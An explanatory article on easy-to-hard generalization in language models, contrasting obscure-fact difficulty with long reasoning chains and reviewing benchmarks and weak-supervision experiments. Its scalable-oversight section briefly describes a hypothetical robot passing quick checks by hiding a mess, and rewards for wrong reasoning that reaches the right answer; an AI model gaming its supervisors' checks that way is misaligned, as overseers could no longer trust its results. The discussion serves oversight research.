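# Obscure facts and long chains of reasoning: two kinds of difficulty in generalizing from easy to hard problems

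## What are the two kinds of difficulty?

A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text and answers questions. Its developers most want good answers to hard questions, but correct answers to train on are scarce for those questions. This is why researchers study easy-to-hard generalization, which is how well a model does on hard problems after training only on easy ones. Problems can be hard in at least two different ways.

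| Question | Answer | What makes it hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | Michio Sugeno | One rare fact |
| A driver takes John to work, 30 miles away, and back again, 5 days a week for 50 weeks. John pays $2 a mile and a $150 bonus every month. What does he pay in a year? | $31,800 | Several calculations, using only common knowledge |
| On what weekday did the US record industry association certify Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold? | Tuesday | A rare date, then calendar arithmetic |

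The award question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The album question extends another SimpleQA question, which asks only for the date, 23 October 2018. Finding the weekday takes a few more steps. The date is 295 days after 1 January, or 42 weeks and one day, and 2018 began on a Monday, so the weekday is Tuesday. Most adults can do this arithmetic, but only if they know the date.

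Knowledge difficulty comes from needing a rare or specialised fact. Compositional depth is the number of dependent steps on the longest path from the given information to the answer. The award question has high knowledge difficulty and close to zero compositional depth, and John's driving bill is the reverse.

*Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) does not accept this split. It defines cognitive complexity as the number of reasoning steps, so a harder problem is one with more steps. SimpleQA is hard to reconcile with that view. Its questions involve almost no reasoning, yet GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, answered only 38.2% of them correctly. The figure is low partly because the question writers kept only questions for which at least one of four OpenAI model answers was wrong. Still, they found thousands of such questions, and nearly all of them would count as easy if difficulty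 were measured by the number of steps.

Facts and reasoning steps can also alternate within one question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a riddle that asks for the name of a future wife. Her first name is the same as that of the mother of the 15th first lady of the United States, and her surname is the maiden name of the second assassinated president's mother. Each step requires looking up a fact. The testers put the relevant Wikipedia articles into the prompt, which removes most of the knowledge difficulty, but the model still has to combine the facts.

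### Depth, width and length

To count steps properly one needs a picture of which result depends on which. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, use a computation graph for this. Each node is a value that turns up while someone carries out a fixed procedure, and arrows run into it from the values that produced it. Their example is long multiplication of 7 × 49, built from small operations such as multiplying two digits, adding and carrying. In slightly simplified form:

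```
inputs     layer 1     layer 2           layer 3     layer 4

7, 9  -->  63  ----->  3 (digit kept)  ----------->  343
            |                                         ^
            +------->  6 (carried)  -->  34 ----------+

^
7, 4  -->  28  ---------------------------+
```

In 7 × 49, the inputs are the digits 7, 4 and 9. The longest path runs from 7 and 9 to 63, to the carried 6, to 34 (which is 28 + 6), and to 343. It has four steps, so the depth is four. Extra helpers can't shorten this path, because each value on it depends on the one before, but a helper could work out the product 28 at any time before the addition. Each further digit in the longer number adds two steps, a carry and an addition, so 7 × 499 has depth six.

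Width is the number of results one must hold at once. Computing 7 × 49 requires holding at most three: the 3 and the carried 6 from 7 × 9 = 63, and the 28 from 7 × 4. A task made of twenty separate one-digit products has width but almost no depth. The formula in *Faith and Fate* uses the most common distance of a node from the inputs. Taken literally, that is a distance, not a count, but the paper's stated aim is to measure how many values the solver holds in parallel.

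A plain count of steps mixes up work and depth. John's driving bill takes six operations, but the longest path has only four: 60 miles a day, $120 a day, $30,000 a year, and $31,800 with the bonus. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same problem and puts it at eight reasoning steps, because its measure counts the steps of a written solution. That is a reasonable measure of work, but not of depth.

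The length of a question is also a poor guide to its difficulty. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,800 questions that look simple but take a lot of work to answer. For one about constellations, the solver must know all 88 official constellations, sort them into groups, count each group and compare the counts. The benchmark scores every question separately on the size of the set of things one must know and the longest path of operations on that set. (The paper calls the first "knowledge width", which is unrelated to the width of a computation graph.) Conversely, a question about a long document may be settled by one sentence in it. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) therefore scores reasoning depth separately from how much of a text a question draws on and how scattered the evidence is.

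A problem's depth depends on the procedure used to solve it, and a problem can have several. Someone multiplying 7 by 49 can save steps by noticing that 49 is 50 − 1 and computing 350 − 7. Someone who remembers that 343 is seven cubed hardly needs to compute at all. A stored fact can therefore replace a chain of reasoning, so a problem that is deep for one solver may be a matter of recall for another. The two kinds of difficulty are still distinct, but which kind a problem poses always depends on what the solver already has in memory.

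### Why supervisors struggle

Amodei, Olah and colleagues raised the supervision problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), calling it scalable oversight. They imagined a robot that cleans an office. Its designers care about how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. In this version of the problem, the supervisor is competent but doesn't have a few hours for every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass those by hiding the mess.

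The term has since widened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the 2016 definition alongside one from 2022 by Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors at most relevant skills. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the difficulty to both the cost of frequent checking and the complexity of what is being checked.

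A supervisor who doesn't know an obscure fact, such as whether Michio Sugeno won the award, can't work it out by thinking longer, but might find it with a search engine. When Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions to a third person who had not seen the reference answers, that person agreed with 94.4% of the reference answers. So the missing knowledge is easy to supply when somebody has put the fact on the web, but hard to supply when knowing it takes specialist training. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that people with or studying for a PhD can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong.

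With a long chain of reasoning, the supervisor may be able to do each step and still fail at the whole, because they run out of time or make a mistake. If a careful checker makes an error on 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

Checking a random sample of the steps may save no work if only one step is wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organiser tests one at random, a bad schedule fails the test with probability at least 1/J. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, it would take about 300 random tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, whereas testing every requirement once takes 100 tests. Random checks work well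 when an error affects many places at once.

### How models learn, and from whom

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples, usually by predicting the next word when the examples are text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset suited to a particular purpose. For in-context learning, a user puts a few solved examples into the prompt, and the model continues in the same way without any change to the network. Hase and colleagues count this as a form of training and use eight or ten examples.

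A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For 7 × 49, the model would write 7 × 9 = 63, carry the 6, and then write 7 × 4 + 6 = 34 to get 343. Without a chain of thought, it would have to produce 343 from the digits without writing any steps.

Reinforcement learning from checked answers rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check. It suits mathematics and programming, where software can compare a number or run a program. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites these automatic checks as one reason the method became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. No person needs to read the steps, but if the check covers only the final answer, a wrong step that happens to lead to the right number gets the same reward as a sound one.

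All of these except pretraining need a source of examples or verdicts. Weak supervision is a training signal from a source that cannot reliably label the hard problems, and it takes three forms.

One approach is to train the model only on easy problems that the supervisor can label correctly, in the hope that it also learns to solve harder ones. Hase and colleagues tested this on science, trivia and arithmetic questions, and training on easy examples usually produced at least 70% of the gain from training on hard ones.

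**Error-prone labels on hard problems.** The supervisor attempts the hard questions and gets some wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by fine-tuning a large model on a small model's answers. The large model could learn the small model's mistakes. These are harder to average away than random noise because they cluster on the questions that are difficult for the small model.

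**A judge weaker than the model.** The judge reads a stronger model's arguments and decides whether to believe them, rather than writing answers itself. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separated two ways in which a judge can be weak. In some tasks, the judge could not see an article that the arguing models had read. In others, everyone had the same information but the judge was a less capable model, for example on mathematics or logic. This resembles the split between missing facts and long chains of reasoning, but the match is imperfect because the arguing models could quote the hidden article and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real. A judge facing a claim about an obscure award may have no such tool. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats Kenton and colleagues'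 call for experiments in which judge and model differ in reasoning and factual knowledge, not only in what they may read.

### The hypothesis and its opposite

The hypothesis being tested is that weak supervision works for obscure facts but fails on long chains of reasoning. The case for it starts with Burns and colleagues' claim that a weak supervisor only has to draw out knowledge the strong model already has, rather than teach it anything new. This is usually called elicitation. If the model learned about Sugeno's award during pretraining, a few easy questions about famous awards might be enough to show it what kind of answer the user wants.

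Recent evidence makes the first half of that plausible. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply the missing name or date when shown the original text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without a chain of thought, they failed to recall 25–33% of them when the question was reworded or asked in the reverse direction. A chain of thought recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly available. Models therefore store a lot of knowledge that training could draw out. However, Wikipedia is a favourable test, since developers are likely to give it priority in pretraining. Models would presumably do worse on facts from an unscanned archive.

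A model cannot rely on stored answers for problems that require long chains of reasoning. For example, there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and a model that has not memorised a pair's product has to work it out step by step and can make a mistake at any step. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-3, fine-tuned on small multiplications, failed on larger ones.

The opposite expectation rests on what a supervisor can check. Anyone who knows the times tables can check each arrow in the graph of 7 × 49, even if they can't do the whole calculation in their head. If a long solution breaks into steps like that, a weak but patient supervisor can still give a strong signal about it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says that theories of scalable oversight generally assume something similar, that the right answer is hard for people to compute but can be certified.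 It objects that being able to certify answers does not explain how a model learns the right function. A supervisor might catch every mistake in a model's long solutions while the model still produces few good ones.

Step-by-step checking has also had mixed results when people do it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

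When a model lacks a fact altogether, there may be no steps to check. For example, calendar arithmetic can't produce the date on which *Cry Pretty* went Gold. Calderon and colleagues did see models use a chain of thought to correctly answer questions about facts they had apparently not stored, by inferring from related facts or making educated guesses, but this was less common.

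## How can the two kinds of difficulty be measured separately?

Suppose two language models each answer 60% of a test correctly. One loses most of its marks on obscure facts and the other on long calculations. A search engine would help the first model and do little for the second, but nobody could tell from their scores which is which.

Scores for questions have the same problem. Few models may answer a question correctly because few know a fact it requires, or because few can complete a chain of steps without a mistake. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a science question that requires recalling a fact and then using it in several steps of inference. They place tasks on a continuum between recall and reasoning because most tasks need some of both. But a single continuum can't represent a question that needs a lot of both,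 or little of either, so measuring the two kinds of difficulty separately takes at least two scales.

### Seven measures of hardness

Hase and colleagues used seven measures to sort questions into easy and hard so that they could train models on one group and test them on the other.

| Measure | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| Grade level | The stage of schooling at which people can typically answer |
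| Expert rating | A judgement of easy, medium or hard |
| Cognitive skill | The type of thinking required, from remembering (1) to evaluating (5) |
| Question length | Number of words |
| Answer length | Number of characters |
| Reasoning steps | Number of steps in a solution written by a person |
| Model loss | How little probability smaller models give to the right answer |

The questions came from four existing sets. ARC contains US school science questions, and the questions selected from MMLU cover science, mathematics and computing at high-school and college level. StrategyQA has yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, including the one about John's driving bill.

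Model loss is the only one of the seven measures that doesn't rely on a human idea of hardness. For the standard version, Hase and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on between 5 and 900 examples, and averaged the probability that these models gave to the right answer. A question counts as hard if this average is low, so the small models stand in for a supervisor weaker than the model being trained.

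A much larger model did worse on the questions rated harder on each measure, except for answer length on MMLU, so the measures reflect real differences in difficulty. But the correlations between them were fairly low, and a question near the top on one measure could easily rank in the middle on another.

Grade level and the number of reasoning steps are the relevant measures for separating facts from steps. Questions for higher grades involve more specialised facts, and the step count is the closest measure of compositional depth. ARC and MMLU have grade levels, while StrategyQA and GSM8K have step counts, so none of the four datasets has both for the same questions. The low correlations therefore show that "hard" has several meanings, but they can't show how strongly knowledge difficulty and depth are correlated.

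### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Model loss depends on which few models one happens to pick. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, gets around this by using many test-takers and estimating question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, has one number for the ability of each test-taker, θ, and one for the difficulty of each question, β:

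```
P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^-(θ - β))
```

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, since 1 / (1 + e^-1) = 0.73, and a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 2. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of right and wrong answers.

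The formula has no term for why a question is hard. If a test has equal numbers of fact questions and chain questions, one model might get 90% of the fact questions and 30% of the chain questions, while another gets 30% of the fact questions and 90% of the chain questions. The Rasch model would give both models the same ability and both kinds of question the same difficulty, and it would predict 60% in all four cases.

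In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to six datasets, with language models as the students. They used answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset, taken from a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. As a check, they tested newer models that had not been used to make the difficulty estimates. These models' accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

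They then compared estimated difficulty with the human measures, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation between estimated difficulty and number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The correlation with answer length was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Grade level barely predicted estimated difficulty, since the ARC questions at each grade were spread almost evenly over the difficulty range.

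Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. That seems right for grade level, but the correlation of −0.08 for number of steps does not show that models can handle reasoning of any depth. In competition problems, a short solution can depend on an idea that is hard to find, and a long one can be routine algebra. A step count also measures the amount of work in a solution rather than its depth. GSM8K problems use only common knowledge and basic arithmetic, so the number of steps is one of the few things that varies much between them. The correlation of 0.49 is therefore probably closer to the effect of changing depth and little else.

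### Rating what each question demands

Researchers can rate each question on several scales if a single number can't separate the causes of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 such scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

Five scales cover knowledge of everyday life, the natural sciences, the applied sciences, formal sciences such as mathematics, and the social sciences together with the humanities. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds. The remaining two rate how unusual a question is and how much time it would take a competent person. The time scale is included because test writers can make a question harder by combining many easy parts. Ten simple additions in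 one question leave more room for error than one, but they don't require a better grasp of numbers.

For example, a logic puzzle might describe how five groups, A to E, are related (such as "every A is a B" and "no C is a D") and ask what follows about A and E. The puzzle might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample that five people also rated, the rank correlation between its ratings and the people's agreed ratings averaged 0.86.

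Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one of interest. A question with level 4 for natural science and level 5 for logic is excluded from the natural-science measurement, because a model might fail it on the logic. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each level, and define the ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, 3,785 questions remained for natural science and the curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. The model should therefore answer about half of the questions at that level correctly, and more of the easier ones.

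Unlike an average score, this number doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama's accuracy on the 3,785 questions was 62%. Repeating all the level-5 questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but the share of correct answers at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a LessWrong forum post that applies the scales to 21 models, points out that the scores also don't change when other models are added to the comparison. Rasch estimates can change. The scores are weakest at the top of the scale, because some of the best models have abilities above 5, where there are no rated questions and the curve is an extrapolation.

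Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1 from 2024. Knowledge abilities depended mostly on size, and were high for very large models and lower for small ones, including distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model. Training models to reason with a long chain of thought most clearly improved logical and quantitative reasoning. Models with this training also scored better at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, on questions about what other people believe, though there were only about 300 of those questions.

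This is good evidence that the two kinds of difficulty are separate for models, because size mainly affects one and reasoning training the other. But it isn't a controlled experiment, since the models' developers changed much more than size or chain-of-thought training between releases.

The ratings also help predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model gets right and one that it gets wrong, a simple statistical program that uses only the ratings (and how guessable each answer is) can tell which is which about 84% of the time. For benchmarks that weren't used to train the program, the figure was 75%. The scales also explain some contradictory results about whether AI can reason, since the two sides of that debate had relied on tests with very different demands. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*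 says the scales resolve the debate, but they can't settle disagreements about what reasoning is.

### Holding one kind of difficulty fixed

Ratings describe existing questions, in which the two kinds of difficulty often increase together. A more direct method is to write pairs of questions that differ in only one kind of difficulty.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of difficulty by changing names. It takes facts from Wikidata, a public database, and uses them to generate more than 6,000 linked pages in two versions. One version uses real names and the other uses invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. One question in the real version asks who the birthplace of the actor Ryan Reynolds is named after (George Vancouver). The invented version asks the same about Derek Veylan,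 who was born in Metronis. Both questions require finding the birthplace and then who it was named after, but no facts that a model learned in pretraining help with Derek Veylan.

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as the score with real names minus the score with invented names. They tested six models on 1,200 pairs of questions that combine two to four facts, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the right answer. Without documents, the models scored about 20 on the real version and close to 0 on the invented one. When the prompt contained ten pages, including all the necessary ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones, so unfamiliar names didn't make the facts harder to combine.

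The gap reappeared when the models had to find the pages themselves. Compared with having no documents, GPT-5-mini's gap was 4.0 points wider with a single search and 5.2 points narrower when the model could alternate between searching and reasoning. The search tool contributed to the gap by finding fewer of the right pages in the invented world.

In another task, models had to get from one page to another by clicking on links. When they could see only the links, they reached the target 20 to 30 percentage points more often in the real world. Letting GPT-5-mini read the pages narrowed its gap by 9.3 points. One model headed for the Brussels metropolitan area through Ghent, reasoning that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. Stored knowledge can save steps here, as it can when multiplying 7 × 49.

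Ma, Du and colleagues (2024), in *KOR-Bench*, tried to remove the need for outside knowledge. They wrote 125 new rules, such as made-up mathematical operators and altered ciphers, and set ten problems on each, with the rule in the prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 72.9% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 58.0%. On ciphers, where the solver has to carry out a procedure step by step, the scores were 82.8% and 42.8%. These models are now old, but the pattern fits the finding of Zhou and colleagues that reasoning training helps most on problems that depend least on recall.

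Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, kept the facts fixed and made them harder to use. They work with Korean exam questions and give each question two levels. The knowledge level runs from K0 (none) to K3 (professional). The application level runs from A0 to A3:

- A0: the recalled fact is itself the answer.
- A1: the question states how the fact fits the case.
- A2: the solver has to judge whether the case meets the condition of a rule.
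- A3: two or more rules compete, and the solver has to decide which one governs the case.

GPT-5.5 listed the facts behind an existing question and wrote new questions at a higher application level, meant to need only those facts. Of 1,964 candidates, 287 made it into the benchmark after automatic and human checks. Without the explicit list of facts, 20.4% of the candidates required outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% with it.

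Thirty of the original questions have a complete set of questions at levels A1, A2 and A3 that depend on the same facts. Kim and colleagues sorted three Korean models' wrong answers to these sets by type of error. Failures to apply a fact correctly made up 37.3% of the errors at A1, 60.0% at A2 and 76.9% at A3, while failures of knowledge fell from 41.8% at A1 to 14.3% at A3. These are shares of the errors, so they could change this way even if the models did no worse at higher levels. Some models did do worse, such as the Korean model A.X K1, which fell from 51.7% correct at A2 to 21.7% at A3. But GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, scored 93.3% at both.

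Kim and colleagues also tested the models on all 287 questions with the relevant facts in the prompt. At A2, seven of the eight models scored between 83.3% and 100%. At A3, accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%, and it rose by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points when the prompt also included an explanation of how the facts relate. Missing facts alone can't explain the remaining A3 errors. Long chains of reasoning may not explain them either, since an A3 question may take only a step or two once the solver has picked the right rule.

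### Removing one step at a time

In *Ladders of Thought*, Liu, Magelinski and colleagues (2026) change the number of steps directly. They have a model rewrite a problem so that an intermediate result replaces the information it came from. In the problem about John's driving bill, the model could state that he travels 60 miles a day instead of giving the distance to work and mentioning the return trip. This removes one calculation without changing the answer. Repeating the process produces a series of easier versions, each one step shorter than the last. In an audit of 500 rewrites by GPT-5, 98.0% were clearly easier than the original and 98.6% kept the same answer.

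Liu and colleagues used a model to estimate the fewest steps each problem would take, grouped the problems by that number, and trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the groups. Training from few steps to many worked better than a random order, and the reverse order worked worst. The best schedule kept returning to the step counts on which the model was improving fastest. Ordering problems by step count also worked better than ordering them by how often a model failed, which makes sense if failure rates reflect other causes of error as well as depth.

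The gains over ordinary training on a stronger model's written solutions were largest in simple arithmetic. OPT-2.7B, an older model with 2.7 billion parameters, went from 8.3% to 40.4% on a set of addition and subtraction problems, with five attempts at each. On GSM8K, it gained only three points. Results were mixed on questions that combine facts. After training on science questions, the same model fell from 43.6% to 24.0% on one set of these, MuSiQue, while a smaller model of the same family gained 25 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue depends more on retrieving facts. But they put the relevant sentences in the prompt, so a lack of facts is at most part of the explanation.

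### What each measure mixes in

Competition level is a popular measure of difficulty in mathematics, but the knowledge and depth of reasoning required rise together. An olympiad problem tends to require more theorems and a longer argument than a school contest problem, so a model that does well in the school contest and badly in the olympiad could lack either the knowledge or the ability to reason at length. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in existing Korean exams. In their data, 40.3% of the A1 questions and 77.3% of the A3 questions required professional knowledge, and nearly three quarters of the A3 questions came from a single set of licensing exams.

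Step counts depend on who writes the solution, since one person may write in three lines what another writes in one. They can also reflect knowledge difficulty. In StrategyQA, the number of steps is the number of facts to combine, so a model is more likely to be missing a fact when a question has more steps.

Rasch difficulty includes anything that makes models fail, even ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. The demand scales of Zhou and colleagues are more specific, but none measures depth. A long chain of easy calculations and a set of unrelated sums would both raise the time rating. To study depth with these ratings, a researcher would also have to count the dependent steps.

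The matched designs have narrower problems. Invented names stop a model from using what it knows about particular people and places, but it can still use general knowledge, such as that cities can have namesakes. KLEAR's automatic screen kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got wrong, so the accuracy figures are probably lower than they would be on unselected questions. The knowledge levels GPT-5.4 assigned to existing questions also matched human annotators' levels only 56.7% of the time.

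Neither SynthWorlds nor KLEAR checks in advance which of the facts a particular model has learned, so a wrong answer about Ryan Reynolds' birthplace could come from either a missing fact or a failure to combine two learned ones.

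## Does training on easy questions prepare a model for hard ones?

Hase and colleagues tested the same language model on hard questions after showing it easy examples with correct answers, hard examples with correct answers, or no examples. If easy examples help almost as much as hard ones, a supervisor who can label only easy questions loses little.

Most of the results come from Llama-2-70b, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. It is a base model, meaning it had no training beyond pretraining. Hase and colleagues repeated some of the tests on smaller versions of Llama-2, on its chatbot version, and on Qwen-72b and Mixtral-8x7b.

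They used three training methods. For in-context learning, they put ten solved examples into the prompt for ARC and MMLU, and eight for StrategyQA and GSM8K. For a linear probe, they left the network unchanged and trained a simple scoring rule on its internal activity to pick an answer. For QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, they trained a small set of added parameters. The probe and QLoRA used 160 examples each. More would have left too few hard questions for testing, since the MMLU selection has only 603 at college level. The examples included a written chain of thought for GSM8K and in the main StrategyQA tests. They ran each experiment five times with different randomly chosen examples.

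### The share of the gain that easy data delivers

Supervision gap recovered compares the gain from easy examples with the gain from hard ones:

```
            accuracy with easy examples - accuracy with no examples
recovered = -------------------------------------------------------
            accuracy with hard examples - accuracy with no examples
```

Suppose a model gets 50% of hard test questions right with no examples, 57% with easy examples and 60% with hard examples. Easy examples add 7 points and hard examples add 10, so easy examples recover 70% of the gain from hard ones.

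The ratio becomes unstable when hard examples raise accuracy only slightly. If they raise it from 50% to 52% and easy examples raise it to 51.5%, the share recovered is 75%. A one-point change in accuracy with easy examples, about six questions out of 603, would move that share up to 125% or down to 25%.

In the comparison of model sizes on MMLU, training on easy examples and training on hard ones led to accuracies within 0.4 points of each other for all three Llama-2 models. Easy examples recovered 109% of the gain from hard examples for the 7-billion-parameter model, 75% for the 13-billion version and 97% for the largest. The 13-billion model's missing quarter was at most 0.4 points, so the hard examples can't have added more than about 1.6 points to its accuracy.

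These are the main results for Llama-2-70b with examples in the prompt:

| Test set | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 points |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% | ±59 points |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% | ±93 points |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | ±60 points |

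The margins of error in the table are far too wide to establish that weak supervision copes better with specialised facts than with long chains of reasoning. The estimates point in that direction, since easy data recovered nearly all the benefit of training on hard data when the hard questions came from a higher grade, and less when they had more steps. But only the ARC result is precise. The range for StrategyQA runs from −21% to 165%, which is compatible with easy examples being useless and with their being much better than hard ones.

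### From third grade to college

The widest gap in difficulty that Hase and colleagues tested was between third-grade science and college-level science, mathematics and computing. When used as examples in the prompt, high-school questions recovered 97% of the gain on college questions, eighth-grade questions 74%, and third-grade questions 57%.

The fall from 97% to 74% probably overstates the effect of difficulty. The high-school and college questions both come from MMLU, while the eighth-grade questions come from ARC and also differ in style and subject. The fall from 74% to 57% is a cleaner comparison because both groups of examples come from ARC.

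In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, where he did the work, Hase (2024) says that models trained on third-grade questions score almost as well on college-level questions as models trained on college-level ones. This is compatible with recovering only 57% of the gain from college-level training, because most of a model's score doesn't depend on the examples. On the whole MMLU selection, Llama-2-70b got 48% right with no examples and 57% with ten randomly chosen ones. If the gain on the college questions is similar, a model that recovers 57% of it scores less than four points below one trained on college-level questions.

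Grade level is also an impure measure of knowledge difficulty. One college question in the paper gives a list of assignments, such as A := B + C, and asks how quickly they could run on as many processors as needed. The answer depends on which assignments must wait for others. The question is almost literally about compositional depth, and a high-school course could teach all the facts it requires.

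### From short solutions to long ones

GSM8K is the better test of depth, since its problems need only common knowledge and arithmetic. Fine-tuning on easy data also did worst there. With QLoRA, the share recovered stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA but not on GSM8K. Hase and colleagues point out that models trained on easy GSM8K problems did as well as models trained on hard ones when the test included problems of every length. That matters for building a generally useful model, but it offers little reassurance about long problems, because easy training helped most on the short and medium ones.

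The share recovered can also be high while a model fails at most of the hard problems. Easy examples in the prompt were nearly as good as hard ones for Llama-2-70b, but the model solved only 24% to 28% of the problems with 6–11 steps, whether the examples were easy, medium or hard.

Much of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning the format of a solution rather than from learning arithmetic. Across problems of all lengths, Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% with no examples and 56.2% with eight. Eight examples can't teach a model to multiply or to keep track of quantities in a story, so it must have been able to do most of this already. The examples showed it how to set out a solution and where to put the answer, and two-step examples can show that about as well as eight-step ones. So the 79% for GSM8K probably combines a large benefit from format, which easy examples provide in full, with a smaller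 one from seeing long solutions, which they don't provide.

StrategyQA has a similar complication. Part of the measured gain could come from writing out the reasoning, because the models with examples wrote out a chain of thought while the model with no examples answered yes or no directly. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because it did better than asking the same model to think step by step.

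### Why a few easy examples might be enough

Hase and colleagues explain their results as elicitation, in which a few examples of any difficulty get the model to use what it learned in pretraining. They suggest that the examples may lead the model to rely on an internal representation of whether a statement is true, which would work the same way for third-grade and college science.

Another possible explanation is that the examples only teach the model what an answer looks like. To test this, Hase and colleagues had ChatGPT write trivial questions in the same format, such as which of cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread is usually yellow. If only format mattered, these should have worked as well as real exam questions. Instead, accuracy on the hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, even though every prompt taught the same format. The test covered MMLU and StrategyQA but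 not GSM8K, where format seems to matter most.

The focus on elicitation also limits what the experiments can show. They include no questions chosen because the model lacks the information needed to answer them. If a model has no information about a particular award Michio Sugeno won, it will fail a question about that award whether it is given easy or hard examples. The failure drops out of both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction of the gap recovered, so a model could recover 100% of the gap and still be unable to answer questions about most obscure facts. Hase and colleagues accept this limit because they wanted to elicit information that models may already have. They suggest another experiment that would train on questions about events before some date and test on questions about later events.

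The test questions may also have been in a model's training data. Hase and colleagues suspect that Qwen-72b's training included StrategyQA questions with written reasoning. If a model can recall the answer to a five-fact question, it can answer correctly without learning anything from one-fact examples, so its correct answer is not evidence of generalization.

### When hard examples cost more or contain more mistakes

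The comparison so far used equal numbers of correctly labelled examples, but hard questions take longer to label and people make more mistakes on them. Hase and colleagues therefore assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, and trained linear probes on between 10 and 320 examples. For the same budget, easy data usually led to higher accuracy on hard questions than hard data did.

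The two exceptions were ARC with difficulty measured by cognitive skill, and StrategyQA with difficulty measured by the number of facts to combine. In both, hard data eventually caught up with or overtook easy data. GSM8K wasn't part of this comparison because the probe can only choose between given answers. StrategyQA is therefore the only cost comparison based on the number of steps, and it favours hard data once there is enough of it.

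One test on MMLU assumed that hard examples are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data became the better choice when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Those error rates are high but not unrealistic, since estimates put expert accuracy at about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on difficult graduate-level science questions.

### Ten levels of difficulty

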